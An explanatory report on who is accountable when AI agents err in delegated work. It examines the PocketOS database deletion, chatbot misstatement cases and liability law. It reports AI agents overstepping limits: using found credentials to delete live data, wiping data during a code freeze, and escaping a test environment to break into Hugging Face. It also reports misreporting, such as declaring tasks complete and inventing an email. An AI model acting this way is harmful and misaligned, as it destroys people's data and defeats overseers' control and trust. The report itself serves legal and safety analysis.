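# Accountability and recourse when an AI assistant makes an error in delegated work

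## How an error arises in delegated work and who is involved

An AI assistant is software, built on an AI model, that answers questions, makes recommendations or acts on behalf of a person or a firm. It is usually called an "agent" when it acts through tools, such as by running commands on a computer, changing a database, sending an email or placing an order. Firms increasingly give these assistants a delegated workflow, a whole series of steps that nobody at the firm carries out personally.

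When a step in delegated work goes wrong, somebody loses money, data or time. The assistant owns nothing and cannot pay, so the loss stays with whoever suffered it unless a person or company has to compensate them. Those responsible could include the company that trained the model, the company that sold the tool, or the firm that put it to work. Who is accountable, and what remedy the harmed person can get, depends on law, contracts and technical facts, such as who left which password in which file.

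### The PocketOS deletion

In late April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X on Saturday 25 April. Crane says the deletion happened the previous afternoon, Friday 24 April, though some later coverage gives the wrong day.

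The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6, then the flagship model of the AI company Anthropic. It was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes without touching the live ("production") data, when a login failed because of mismatched credentials. The agent searched for an API token, a string of characters that programs use as a password, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send a single request to Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's data, to delete the volume (a unit of disk storage) that held the production database. Railway's system deleted the volume and its attached backups immediately, without a confirmation step. Crane says it all took nine seconds.

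The most recent backup that PocketOS could restore for itself was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment system kept billing them.

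Several reports describe a 30-hour outage, including the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an incident-database entry with AI-generated text. The figure seems to come from Crane's post, where he wrote that 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. By then PocketOS was running again on the old backup, so the full outage was probably shorter than 30 hours, though some data was missing for longer.

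Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, a report for ABC News, writes that Crane announced the data's recovery on the Sunday. Leib quotes Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as saying that his team restored the backups 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. That count favors Railway, because about two days passed between the deletion and the recovery, and Crane says he publicly alerted Cooper within ten minutes of the deletion.

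Railway gave its explanation the following Tuesday in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Abdelwahab writes there that the company keeps separate off-site copies for disasters, and that the backups had only looked unavailable because the old route the agent used extended the deletion to them. He also concedes that customers who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while the same command sent by a program through the API, the interface for software, took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to API deletions and has also delayed the deletion of backups.

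Railway's post confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine, that the token had access to the whole account, and that one call removed the volume. Crane is the only source for the staging task, the credential mismatch, the unrelated file, the token's original purpose and the nine seconds. His explanation of why the agent acted relies on a "confession" the agent wrote when he questioned it, and Futurism cautioned readers about relying on it.

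### Who controlled what

Six parties appear in this story, and the same six turn up in most disputes over delegated work.

| Party | In the incident | What it controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer: trains the AI model | Anthropic | The model's general tendencies, and what customers learn about its known faults |
| Product vendor: builds the model into a tool and sells it | Cursor | The tool's standing instructions, and the points at which it stops to ask |
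| Deployer: puts the assistant to work and gives it access | PocketOS | The choice of tool, the project rules, the files and passwords within reach, its own backups |
| User: gives the particular instruction | Apparently Crane | The wording of the task |
| Infrastructure provider: runs the systems the assistant acts on | Railway | What each token can do, and what happens when a deletion request arrives |
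| Affected person: bears the result | The rental firms and their customers | Nothing |

Any of the four companies could probably have prevented the loss by itself, so it is hard to blame only one of them.

Anthropic had already seen similar behaviour in its own offices. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report on testing published with the model in February 2026, describes cases that closely resemble the first half of the PocketOS incident. Staff had asked the model to submit a code change on the site GitHub, but it was not logged in. It searched for and used an access token that it was aware belonged to someone else. On another occasion it used a token for the messaging service Slack to post in a public channel from its user's account. Anthropic called this behaviour "overly agentic", found that better prompting fixed some of it in coding work, and changed its own coding tool, Claude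 Code, accordingly, but PocketOS was using a different tool, Cursor. The system card also reports that Opus 4.6 was less prone than earlier models to directly destructive actions, in tests that included scenarios about wiping data volumes, so a customer who read all of it would have found both warning and reassurance.

Cursor's documentation, as Crane quotes it, advertised guardrails that can stop tool calls that might destroy production environments, but they did not stop this call. Railway had built an undo window for people but did not include it in the interface that programs use.

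In his own list of failures, Crane named Cursor, Railway and the backup design. He left out PocketOS, which had kept a powerful token in a file the agent could read and had no recent copy of its data elsewhere. Cooper focused on the customer, describing a "rogue customer AI" that held a token with full permissions, though he admitted that the old route lacked the delay.

They also disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full permissions and that users had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replied that tokens could be limited to a workspace, a project or one environment within a project, but that the steps for creating a token had not made this choice obvious. Abdelwahab seems to be right that a better option existed, since a token confined to staging would have prevented the deletion. But these narrower tokens restrict only where a program may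 act, not what it may do there. Railway offered permissions for particular operations only through a separate login route for third-party apps. Crane thought he had a token that could manage domains in production and do nothing else, but Railway may not have offered one.

### What an assistant is told and what its access allows

Instructions and access both restrain an assistant. The instructions are the user's request, the deployer's rules and the vendor's system prompt (standing text that the model receives before any request), and they work only as far as the model follows them. Access is the set of actions that other systems will carry out at the assistant's request. An assistant without the password for an account cannot log in to it, however the model interprets its instructions.

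Crane says that the PocketOS project had explicit safety rules and that Cursor had its own, but the token gave access to the entire account. The rule quoted in the agent's "confession" forbids destructive *git* commands unless the user requests them. Git is a program for tracking versions of code, so the rule's wording did not cover deleting a storage volume at a cloud company. Rules written in advance will often miss the case that matters, though any sensible employee would have seen the point of this one and stopped.

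Clear instructions can still prevent errors. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 500 scenarios in which a user makes a harmless request but a careless agent could do damage while carrying it out. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains, among the junk, an old file with the only copy of the company's live passwords. Each scenario came in two versions, identical except that one included a paragraph setting out what the user had consented to. Claude Code overstepped in none of the paired scenarios with that paragraph and in 17.1% of them without it. The other models in the comparison showed gaps of similar size.

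The design of the product around the model had an even larger effect. Three products with permissive defaults overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model. OpenHands, which is designed to ask before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5%. The rate for the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product, so a deployer who considers only the model misses most of what determines the risk.

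Instructions also fail in places that are hard to predict. When Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 impossible tasks on a simulated desktop, the model often improvised a workaround even where the system prompt discouraged this. When asked to forward an email that was not in the inbox, it sometimes wrote one from invented information and sent it. High stakes do not seem to make agents more hesitant either. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the same operations under two descriptions. The system was described either as a contained development system or as a shared or live one where nobody could undo a mistake. The agents acted in 65.5% of runs under the first description and 64.0% under the second.

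Ji and colleagues conclude that the final safeguard has to be in the systems beneath the agent, which should block or hold a dangerous action regardless of the model's intent. Crane came to the same view, writing that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing". This seems right for irreversible actions. But an agent that cannot delete anything cannot do the clean-up work the firm wanted it for, so somebody has to decide how much power to give it for each task. Firms evidently do get this wrong. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season.

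### Four kinds of error

Not every error involves a deletion. Four kinds recur, and they differ in how the harm comes about.

An error can arise when the assistant makes a false statement and somebody relies on it. During the training of Opus 4.6, for example, Anthropic's reviewers saw the model declare a programming task complete when only some of the tests had passed.

An assistant can make a bad recommendation that a person then acts on. If the agent at PocketOS had only advised Crane that deleting the volume would fix the credential problem, and Crane had deleted it in Railway's dashboard, the database would still have disappeared, but only after a person decided to follow the advice. In this case, Crane would also have had 48 hours to undo the deletion.

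An agent can cause an error by acting beyond the permission it was given. In July 2025, an agent made by Replit changed a live system during a declared "code and action freeze". Fortune (2025), relying on posts by Jason Lemkin, an investor who had been testing the tool, reported that the agent wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

An agent can make an error while taking a kind of action the user authorised. For example, a user tells the agent to delete "the old one", several things fit the description, and the agent deletes the wrong one. Ji and colleagues tested this with 69 types of routine operations task and 2,208 differently worded instructions. When the wording identified a single target, agents did the right thing and changed nothing else in 67.9% of the runs in which they acted. When the wording was vaguest, they did so in 8.6%.

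Across all the researchers' instructions, agents hit a wrong target or went further than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. These rates do not predict how often a well-run firm will have an accident, because the researchers made many of the instructions vague on purpose, used mostly small models and switched off every confirmation step. The comparison between clear and vague wording is more useful because everything else stayed the same.

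It is often hard to tell whether an assistant exceeded a permission or used it badly, as in the PocketOS case. Ji and colleagues treat the case as a problem of unclear scope, because the user meant staging and nothing in the instruction enforced that. Qu and colleagues treat it as a failure of authorisation. Crane's account fits the second reading better, because nobody had asked for a deletion. Other cases are less clear. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* described an assistant that destroyed a year of lecture notes along with the syllabus. Permission to renumber pages is permission to change the file, so whether the assistant exceeded its permission or did the task badly depends on how one describes the permission. A firm in a dispute will choose the description that suits it.

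### Accountability, liability and recourse

Accountability, liability and recourse mean different things, though people use the words almost interchangeably after an accident. Accountability is the duty to explain and answer for an outcome to someone who is entitled to ask and can impose consequences. Liability is a legal obligation to compensate for a loss or to suffer a penalty. Recourse is the practical means by which an affected person gets an error reversed, reviewed, corrected or paid for.

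Crane obtained recourse from Railway before anyone had established liability. He had contacted lawyers by the Saturday, but he got the data back because Railway had an off-site copy and chose to restore it. Without that copy, a legal claim could have won him money at most, and the bookings would have stayed lost.

Railway also gave a public explanation, under commercial pressure. Crane was a paying customer who could leave, and by Leib's count his post had drawn more than 6.8 million views. Cursor and Anthropic faced the same publicity. Leib asked both for comment, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either about its part in the incident (*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026). Their silence has no bearing on whether either company owed anyone anything, since a company can pay a claim without explaining itself or explain itself when it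 owes nothing.

PocketOS was in a more awkward position because it was accountable to its customers but could offer them very little recourse. Its founder spent the weekend on the phone with them and going through their calendars, but PocketOS could not restore what they had lost until another company acted.

The rental firms eventually got their records back, but they had lost a Saturday to emergency manual work. Even if a firm's contract with PocketOS entitled it to compensation for that day, the sum would be small and a lawyer would cost more, so the firm would rationally drop the claim and the liability would go unpaid. A traveller waiting at the counter for a car that the desk could not find was in an even weaker position, because they most likely had no contract with PocketOS, Cursor, Anthropic or Railway, and no reason to have heard of any of them.

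## Whose act it is when an assistant speaks or acts

Neither the rental firms nor the traveller at the counter could have sued the coding agent that deleted the firms' bookings. Courts hear claims against persons, which in law means human beings and certain organisations, such as companies. An AI assistant is neither, so it cannot appear in court or sign a contract in its own name. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects US courts to keep treating AI agents this way. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, takes the same view of English law.

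A claimant has to connect what the assistant did to a person or a firm. Lawyers call this attribution, the rule by which the law treats an assistant's statement or act as somebody's own. Attribution settles only whose act it was, so a passenger who shows that a chatbot's false answer counts as the airline's may still have to prove that the airline was careless and that the answer cost the passenger money.

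### Tool or agent

To decide whose act it is, courts can either treat the assistant as a tool or borrow from the law of agency, which governs people who act for others.

Courts have long used the tool approach for ticket machines. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), an English case about an automatic car park, Lord Denning reasoned that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by presenting it as ready to take money, even if nobody is on duty. Under this approach, whoever uses a tool is responsible for what it produces, including when it malfunctions.

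In agency law, an "agent" is a person, such as a sales representative, who acts for another person, the "principal". The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of US law that courts often follow, requires both to consent to the agent acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. An agent's act can bind the principal in three main ways. The principal may have given permission, expressly or by implication (actual authority). The principal's conduct may have led an outsider reasonably to believe that the agent had permission (apparent authority). Or the principal may have accepted the act afterwards (ratification).

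Frankfurt Kurnit shows how these rules could apply to software. A user's permission settings could count as express authority, and repeatedly letting the assistant do a task without intervening could count as implied authority. A firm that puts a chatbot on its website gives customers reason to think the chatbot speaks for it. A firm that knowingly keeps the benefit of an unauthorised deal may have ratified the deal.

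The comparison with a human agent fails at several points. Software cannot consent to anything, and the Restatement's commentary says that a program cannot be an agent, calling programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". A customer also cannot sue an AI assistant as they could a human agent. If a sales representative lies to a customer or claims a permission that the employer never gave, the customer can usually sue the representative as well as the employer, and the employer may be able to recover its loss from the representative.

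The limits of authority are a bigger problem, because they protect principals. An employer is not generally responsible for what an employee does on a private errand, and a deployer could use the same rule to avoid responsibility for its assistant's worst errors. Nobody at PocketOS had authorised the deletion, so on a strict agency analysis PocketOS could tell its customers that the act was not its own. The tool approach gives PocketOS no such argument, because a tool cannot act for purposes of its own.

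In *AI and Liability*, the security technologist Schneier (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. He points out that a company would be liable for errors in summaries by writers it had hired, and that a human agent's signature would bind it. If firms could escape liability by blaming faulty AI, he argues, they would have a reason to replace people with it. This is a good argument for attributing an assistant's acts to its deployer, but it works just as well if the law treats the assistant as a tool.

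Agency law fits better when the "agent" is a company, which can consent, pay and appear in court. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let job applicants pursue discrimination claims against Workday, which sells software for screening applicants, on the theory that Workday was an agent of the employers using it. The ruling suggests that a product vendor can be directly liable alongside the deployer.

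### False statements

The best-known case on a chatbot's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that someone who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt booked return flights from Vancouver to Toronto for C$1,630.36, applied for the refund within a week and emailed the airline about it over the winter. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada still did not pay the refund.

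Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this amounted to calling the chatbot a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and he found the submission "remarkable". The separate-entity argument made the case famous, and Schneier and others misattribute the phrase to the airline. The airline's actual argument was, if anything, worse, since a company ordinarily answers for what its human representatives tell customers too.

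Rivers treated the chatbot as part of Air Canada's website and reasoned that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. He then applied the ordinary rules on negligent misrepresentation, which require a claimant to show a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss. Air Canada said the correct rule was available elsewhere on the site, but Rivers replied that customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. The airline also relied on its contract terms but never filed them. Rivers awarded C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the bereavement fare would have cost with taxes and charges. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

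In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message sent to a mailing list for legal academics five days after the decision, Hedley (2024) called the ruling low-level and its analysis rather superficial. This seems fair, because a small-claims tribunal does not bind other courts, and Rivers found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care but did not describe what reasonable care would have been. He had little to analyse, since the airline had provided no information about how the chatbot worked.

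A German court has since heard a much better version of the defence. On 3 April 2025, the website chatbot of a cosmetic clinic run by two doctors, known as Dr Rick and Dr Nick, falsely told an enquirer that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. When the enquirer asked again, it gave the doctors two specialist titles that do not exist. Each time, it offered to book an appointment. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued in the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, which ruled on 12 May 2026.

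The clinic argued that no human decision lay behind the chatbot's answers, because it worked autonomously, on statistical probabilities. It also said that nobody could tell what had caused the error, and that the material supplied to the chatbot contained no false information about the doctors' qualifications. The court accepted for the sake of argument that the clinic had no control over individual answers, but reasoned that the clinic had chosen to run the chatbot and could set its limits. As evidence, the court noted that the clinic had stopped the false answers after the complaint by adding an instruction and a filter for the German word for "specialist". The court therefore treated the chatbot as a technical means of communication and its answers as the clinic's own conduct.

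The clinic also argued that consumers know AI makes mistakes and check what it tells them. The court knew of no general experience that supported this. It thought many people trust machines more than they trust other people, and said the clinic was unlikely to have installed a chatbot that it expected customers to distrust. The court ordered the clinic to stop making the claims and to pay €260 for the cost of the warning letter. It did not decide whether the result would be the same if a user had provoked the false answer with a leading question.

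DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) treats the Hamm and Air Canada rulings as early signs that judges will apply the same standards to chatbots as to static content. In both cases, though, a business was speaking about itself to prospective customers. A statement about somebody else is harder to attribute, particularly if the model has assembled it from other people's web pages.

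### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

The Munich Regional Court (LG München I, 2026) decided such a case on 28 May 2026. It concerned Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above ordinary search results. When a user entered the name of a Munich publishing group and accepted the suggested search term "Betrugsmasche" (scam), the overview began with "Yes" and described dishonest business practices, subscription traps and frequent changes of name. It had mixed up the publisher with other companies. The first source it listed was a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher.

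The publisher and one of its subsidiaries emailed a complaint to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. A similar text was still appearing eight days after the first complaint. On 24 February Google asked for more information.

German law allows a court to order someone to stop interfering with another person's rights even if they were not at fault. It distinguishes those who cause the interference directly from those who only contribute to it. Courts have usually treated search engines as contributors, which are liable only after someone notifies them of an obvious violation, and Google wanted the same treatment here. The court refused because the overview answered the question with its own wording, headings and advice, and made claims that none of the linked pages contained.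 Google had introduced the AI and alone could influence its algorithms, so the court considered the statements Google's own.

Google argued that users could follow the links, and that people generally know not to trust AI output blindly. The court held that being able to disprove a statement through further research does not normally excuse whoever made it. It compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, where the publisher is responsible for a headline that makes sense by itself, because many people read no further. It also noted that the overview would be of little use if users had to check every link.

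The court also gave two reasons for not applying the milder rule for search engines. That rule exists because nobody could use the internet without search engines, but people can find things without AI summaries. The milder rule could also leave a person harmed by a false statement with nobody to sue, because the owners of the linked websites never made the statement and Google would have to act only if it was obviously false.

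The ruling is narrower than some commentators have suggested. It is an interim injunction, so it orders Google to stop, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach, and awards the publisher no damages. The court rejected part of the application. It also left open whether a provider must check an overview only after a complaint, because the publisher had complained and Google had still not checked.

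Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, goes too far in concluding that any company that uses a generative system to communicate with the public now owns what that system says. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) describes a Berlin decision of 1 June 2026 that reached the opposite result. A perfume brand complained that AI Overviews used its trademarks to point shoppers towards cheap imitations. The court found that Google had not itself used the marks, because the text largely reflected the search results, every statement had a link and Google sells no perfume. Trademark law and the law on reputation apply different tests, so the two decisions can both be right. Together they suggest that a summary that stays close to its sources is less likely to count as the provider's own statement.

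Google said it would appeal the Munich ruling, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). Under German procedure, appeals on interim injunctions cannot reach the Federal Court of Justice, so that court is more likely to consider the question through the Hamm case, where the judges allowed a further appeal.

US law is less settled. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Google failed in July 2026 to have Robby Starbuck's claim over false AI-generated statements dismissed. The ruling lets the case continue but does not establish that Google is liable. Section 230, a federal statute, protects online services from liability for information that others provide. Schneier thinks AI Overviews resemble a newspaper article more than a set of search results, because the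 AI rewrites what it finds.

### Contracts that no person reviewed

A contract normally requires two parties to agree, but if an assistant places an order with another program overnight, no human has agreed to the terms of that deal.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that every US state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to one without a person's review. Under section 14, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did or of the resulting terms. A person dealing with an electronic agent can also form a contract by doing something they are free to refuse and have reason to know will complete the deal. Other law determines the terms, though the Act gives individuals a limited right to undo some mistaken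 transactions.

The Act uses the word "agent" but treats the program as a tool. Its official commentary explains that a program has no will of its own, so the person who uses it is responsible for the results. The drafters foresaw programs that would learn from experience and act autonomously, and left the courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

Under the UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), written by the United Nations body that drafts model commercial legislation, a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed what an automated system did. The parties can agree how to attribute a system's actions between themselves. If they have not, an action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose. The other party may not rely on an action if the person using the system could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should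 have known that the person did not expect it. The Model Law is not binding until a country enacts it.

*Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's highest court decided in 2020, shows how hard it is to judge what the other side should have known. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded there using a program. Its programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate, for when too few other orders were visible. On 19 April 2017 a fault in Quoine's systems emptied the order book. The exchange automatically began closing out other customers' positions, buying ether for them from B2C2 at the fallback price. B2C2 received about 3,090 bitcoin for about 309 ether. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

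Quoine argued that the trades were void for mistake. Under that doctrine, a party can escape a contract if it made a fundamental mistake about the terms and the other side knew. Because the programs had no knowledge of their own, the majority asked what B2C2's programmer had known or believed, from the writing of the program until the trades. It found that the programmer had not set the price expecting that only a mistaken buyer would accept it. The judges held, by four to one, that Quoine was liable for reversing the trades. Lord Mance dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the trades. In his view, such a trader would have known at once that something had gone badly wrong.

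The majority's test suits a program that always gives the same output for the same input, and the judges said the program in this case was of that kind. The test works less well for an assistant built on a language model, because no programmer chose the price it offers. Lord Mance's test could apply to either kind of program, which is an advantage as assistants take over purchasing.

Consumers will soon test these rules. If a person asks an assistant to buy running shoes and it orders ten pairs, section 14 makes it hard to argue that there is no contract merely because nobody checked the order. Frankfurt Kurnit says there are no settled answers yet, but thinks the outcome will depend on how much authority the buyer delegated, what the shop could reasonably believe and which confirmations the process included.

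### The defence that the AI acted on its own

A California statute, AB 316, has since 1 January 2026 limited the defences available in lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by AI. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm". The wording covers model developers, product vendors, deployers and users.

AB 316 expressly preserves other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and evidence that somebody else was partly at fault. If a rental firm sued PocketOS in California, PocketOS could not blame the agent's autonomy, but it could still argue that it had no reason to expect that a token for managing domains could be used to delete a database, or that Cursor's guardrails and Railway's lack of a delay were to blame. The statute also does not create a right to compensation, so the rental firm would still have to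 prove its claim. Judges in British Columbia and Hamm rejected the autonomy defence without any such statute, so the main practical gain may be that plaintiffs in California no longer have to argue about it.

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has taken a similar line. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that Ferguson said at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026 that describing AI agents as if they were people was an attempt to shield companies from liability. He said that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" He thought it too early for new laws, and stressed the value of audit trails in showing what happened.

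These remarks indicate how the agency may use its existing powers, but they are neither a rule nor a decision in a case, and a court need not follow them. His example is also the easy one, because somebody who tells a tool to do something has plainly done it themselves. The difficult errors in delegated work are those in which the tool did something nobody told it to do.

### Offences that require intent

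Attribution can make an assistant's act a company's act, but most serious crimes and some civil claims also require a state of mind. If the person who gave the instruction did not intend the result, and the assistant has no intent that the law recognises, that state of mind may be missing.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, raised the problem in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in the autumn of 2026. According to Zweifel-Keegan, Ohm agreed that an agent's actions are not independent of the people who created it, but said that the civil and criminal laws against hacking are badly suited to cover those actions. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes a person who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation.

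*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which an agent in an internal OpenAI test escaped its environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agent carried out roughly 17,600 actions over several days, and no human directed each step. OpenAI had told it to attempt advanced hacking, had reduced its tendency to refuse and had relied on containment that failed. Those choices might support a negligence claim. A criminal case would be harder, because a prosecutor would have to show that somebody intended access to Hugging Face's computers, and on these facts the staff intended the agent to stay inside the test.

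A user's consent may not be enough to let an agent into the user's account with a company, though this difficulty disappears when the company wants the agent to have access. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a federal court in California provisionally barred Perplexity's shopping agent, which was built to log in for its users, from customers' Amazon accounts in March 2026. The court thought Amazon would probably succeed because a customer's consent was not the same as Amazon's. Perplexity appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

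Requiring intent for criminal liability often gives the right result for ordinary errors. A clerk who deletes the wrong file by mistake is not a criminal, and neither is a user whose assistant does the same. But a firm could gain from an assistant's acts that would be crimes if an employee did them deliberately. Legislators could respond by punishing recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk, because courts would then examine the decision to deploy the assistant instead of the assistant's own "mind".

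### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody can fairly be blamed for what some machines do.

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has this control. The manufacturer determines how the machine behaves, and an operator who follows the manual knows what it will do.
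3. A machine that learns can change the rules it follows while it is in use. Neither manufacturer nor operator can then predict or control what it does in a particular case.
4. The machine itself cannot bear responsibility.
5. So for some outcomes it is not fair to hold anybody responsible. Society must either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept the gap.

The third premise does not exactly describe many of today's assistants, because their underlying model does not change during use. But the argument depends only on assistants being hard to predict, and these still are. The clinic in Hamm made nearly the same argument when it said that its chatbot worked autonomously and that nobody could trace the cause of the error.

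The Hamm court answers the third premise well. The clinic could not predict the chatbot's exact words, but it could predict that patients would ask about qualifications and that a chatbot might invent an answer. People often control a risk without controlling each outcome, as a dog's owner does. This reply works only if somebody could foresee the type of error. If an assistant fails in a way that no careful person would have foreseen, Matthias's conclusion still holds as a claim about blame.

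Another reply is that the law can shift a loss without assigning blame. Employers pay for their employees' mistakes however carefully they supervised them, and Google had to withdraw its statements whether or not it was at fault. This deals with compensation but concedes Matthias's point, because it makes people pay without claiming they deserve blame. John Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), thinks this leaves a problem, because people want to punish somebody after a serious harm and may pick a scapegoat if no suitable person exists.

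In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue that Matthias's gap consists of four gaps. It may be unclear who deserves blame, who can explain the decision to those affected, who must explain it to the public, or who has the duty to prevent the next failure.

DeBardeleben is concerned with deterrence. A human operator who loosens a safety check knows they may lose their career, and this affects the decision before they make it. An AI system has no career to lose, and the consequences fall on the people and institutions around it, usually after it has acted. DeBardeleben accepts that organisations should be liable and does not want to make AI a legal person. But he argues that liability works only if the organisation turns it into controls before the assistant acts, for instance by ensuring that the process proposing an action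 is not also its only approver and auditor.

Matthias's responsibility gap seems small for ordinary errors in delegated work. After the PocketOS deletion, blame was hard to assign because there were too many candidates.

### The abandoned idea of electronic persons

The European Parliament once considered holding the machine itself responsible. A draft report from its legal affairs committee, dated 31 May 2016, suggested giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons", with rights and obligations that included making good any damage they caused. In February 2017 Parliament adopted a resolution asking the European Commission to consider this as one long-term option.

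Suing a robot would gain a claimant nothing unless somebody funded it. Compulsory insurance or a compensation fund, both of which Parliament also proposed, could provide the money. But insurance does not require personhood, since drivers must insure their cars even though cars are not legal persons. Personhood would mainly have helped owners, who could have left liability for a risky machine with a legal person that had few assets. Owners can already do something similar with companies. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a 1966 New York case, the taxi that hit the victim belonged to a company with two cabs and the minimum insurance, one of ten such companies that one man allegedly controlled. The court would not let the victim pursue the owner personally on the claim as first pleaded.

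More than 150 experts in law, robotics and ethics signed an open letter against the proposal in 2018, and the Commission never took it up. In 2019 the Commission's own expert group concluded that autonomous systems did not need legal personality, since existing persons could answer for the harm such systems cause. In October 2020 Parliament adopted a new resolution on liability for AI, stating that AI systems have no legal personality.

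## Liability for carelessness

Even when an assistant's act counts as a company's own, the person harmed usually has to prove negligence, the legal wrong of causing loss through carelessness, unless a contract or a special statute covers the loss. The claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, and that the defendant breached that duty and caused a foreseeable kind of loss. The defendant may argue that an intervening act or event caused the loss, or that the claimant was partly to blame.

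Few such claims over AI have reached the English courts. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues), a legal statement published by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce on 7 July 2026, concludes that existing law can deal with them. The statement does not bind the courts, but a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos, chairs the Taskforce, and courts have often cited its earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities. Whittaker, who sat in the expert group that advised the drafters, notes these citations in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*

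The United States has no equivalent document, and negligence there is mostly state law, but the elements are nearly the same. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo predicts that US courts will not hold AI makers liable without fault if judges regard the technology as socially useful. Claimants would then have to prove carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards.

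### Who owes a duty of care

A radiologist owes the patient a duty of care whether they read a scan by eye or with software. It is harder to tell whether a company owes a duty to a patient it has never dealt with. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the Taskforce thinks that the developer of a scan-reading tool may owe the patient a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to spot. A developer that has already sent out updates to address such risks is more likely to have taken on a duty. Even so, the law firm thinks developers face more risk if they leave a known fault unfixed.

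The developer of a general-purpose model is less exposed to negligence claims than a company that builds a specific product on it. People use these models for so many things that a claimant may struggle to show that the developer could have foreseen the particular use. By contrast, a company that builds a scan-reading tool on the model knows what the tool is for and can test it on scans. English courts are also reluctant to impose a duty of care towards an unlimited class of people.

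The Taskforce's reasoning applies better to how customers use a model than to how the model tends to behave. Anthropic could not foresee every job that customers would give Claude Opus 4.6, but its system card had described the model using other people's access tokens. A claimant could argue that Anthropic foresaw this behaviour, whatever the job, and the reasoning does not seem to rule that out.

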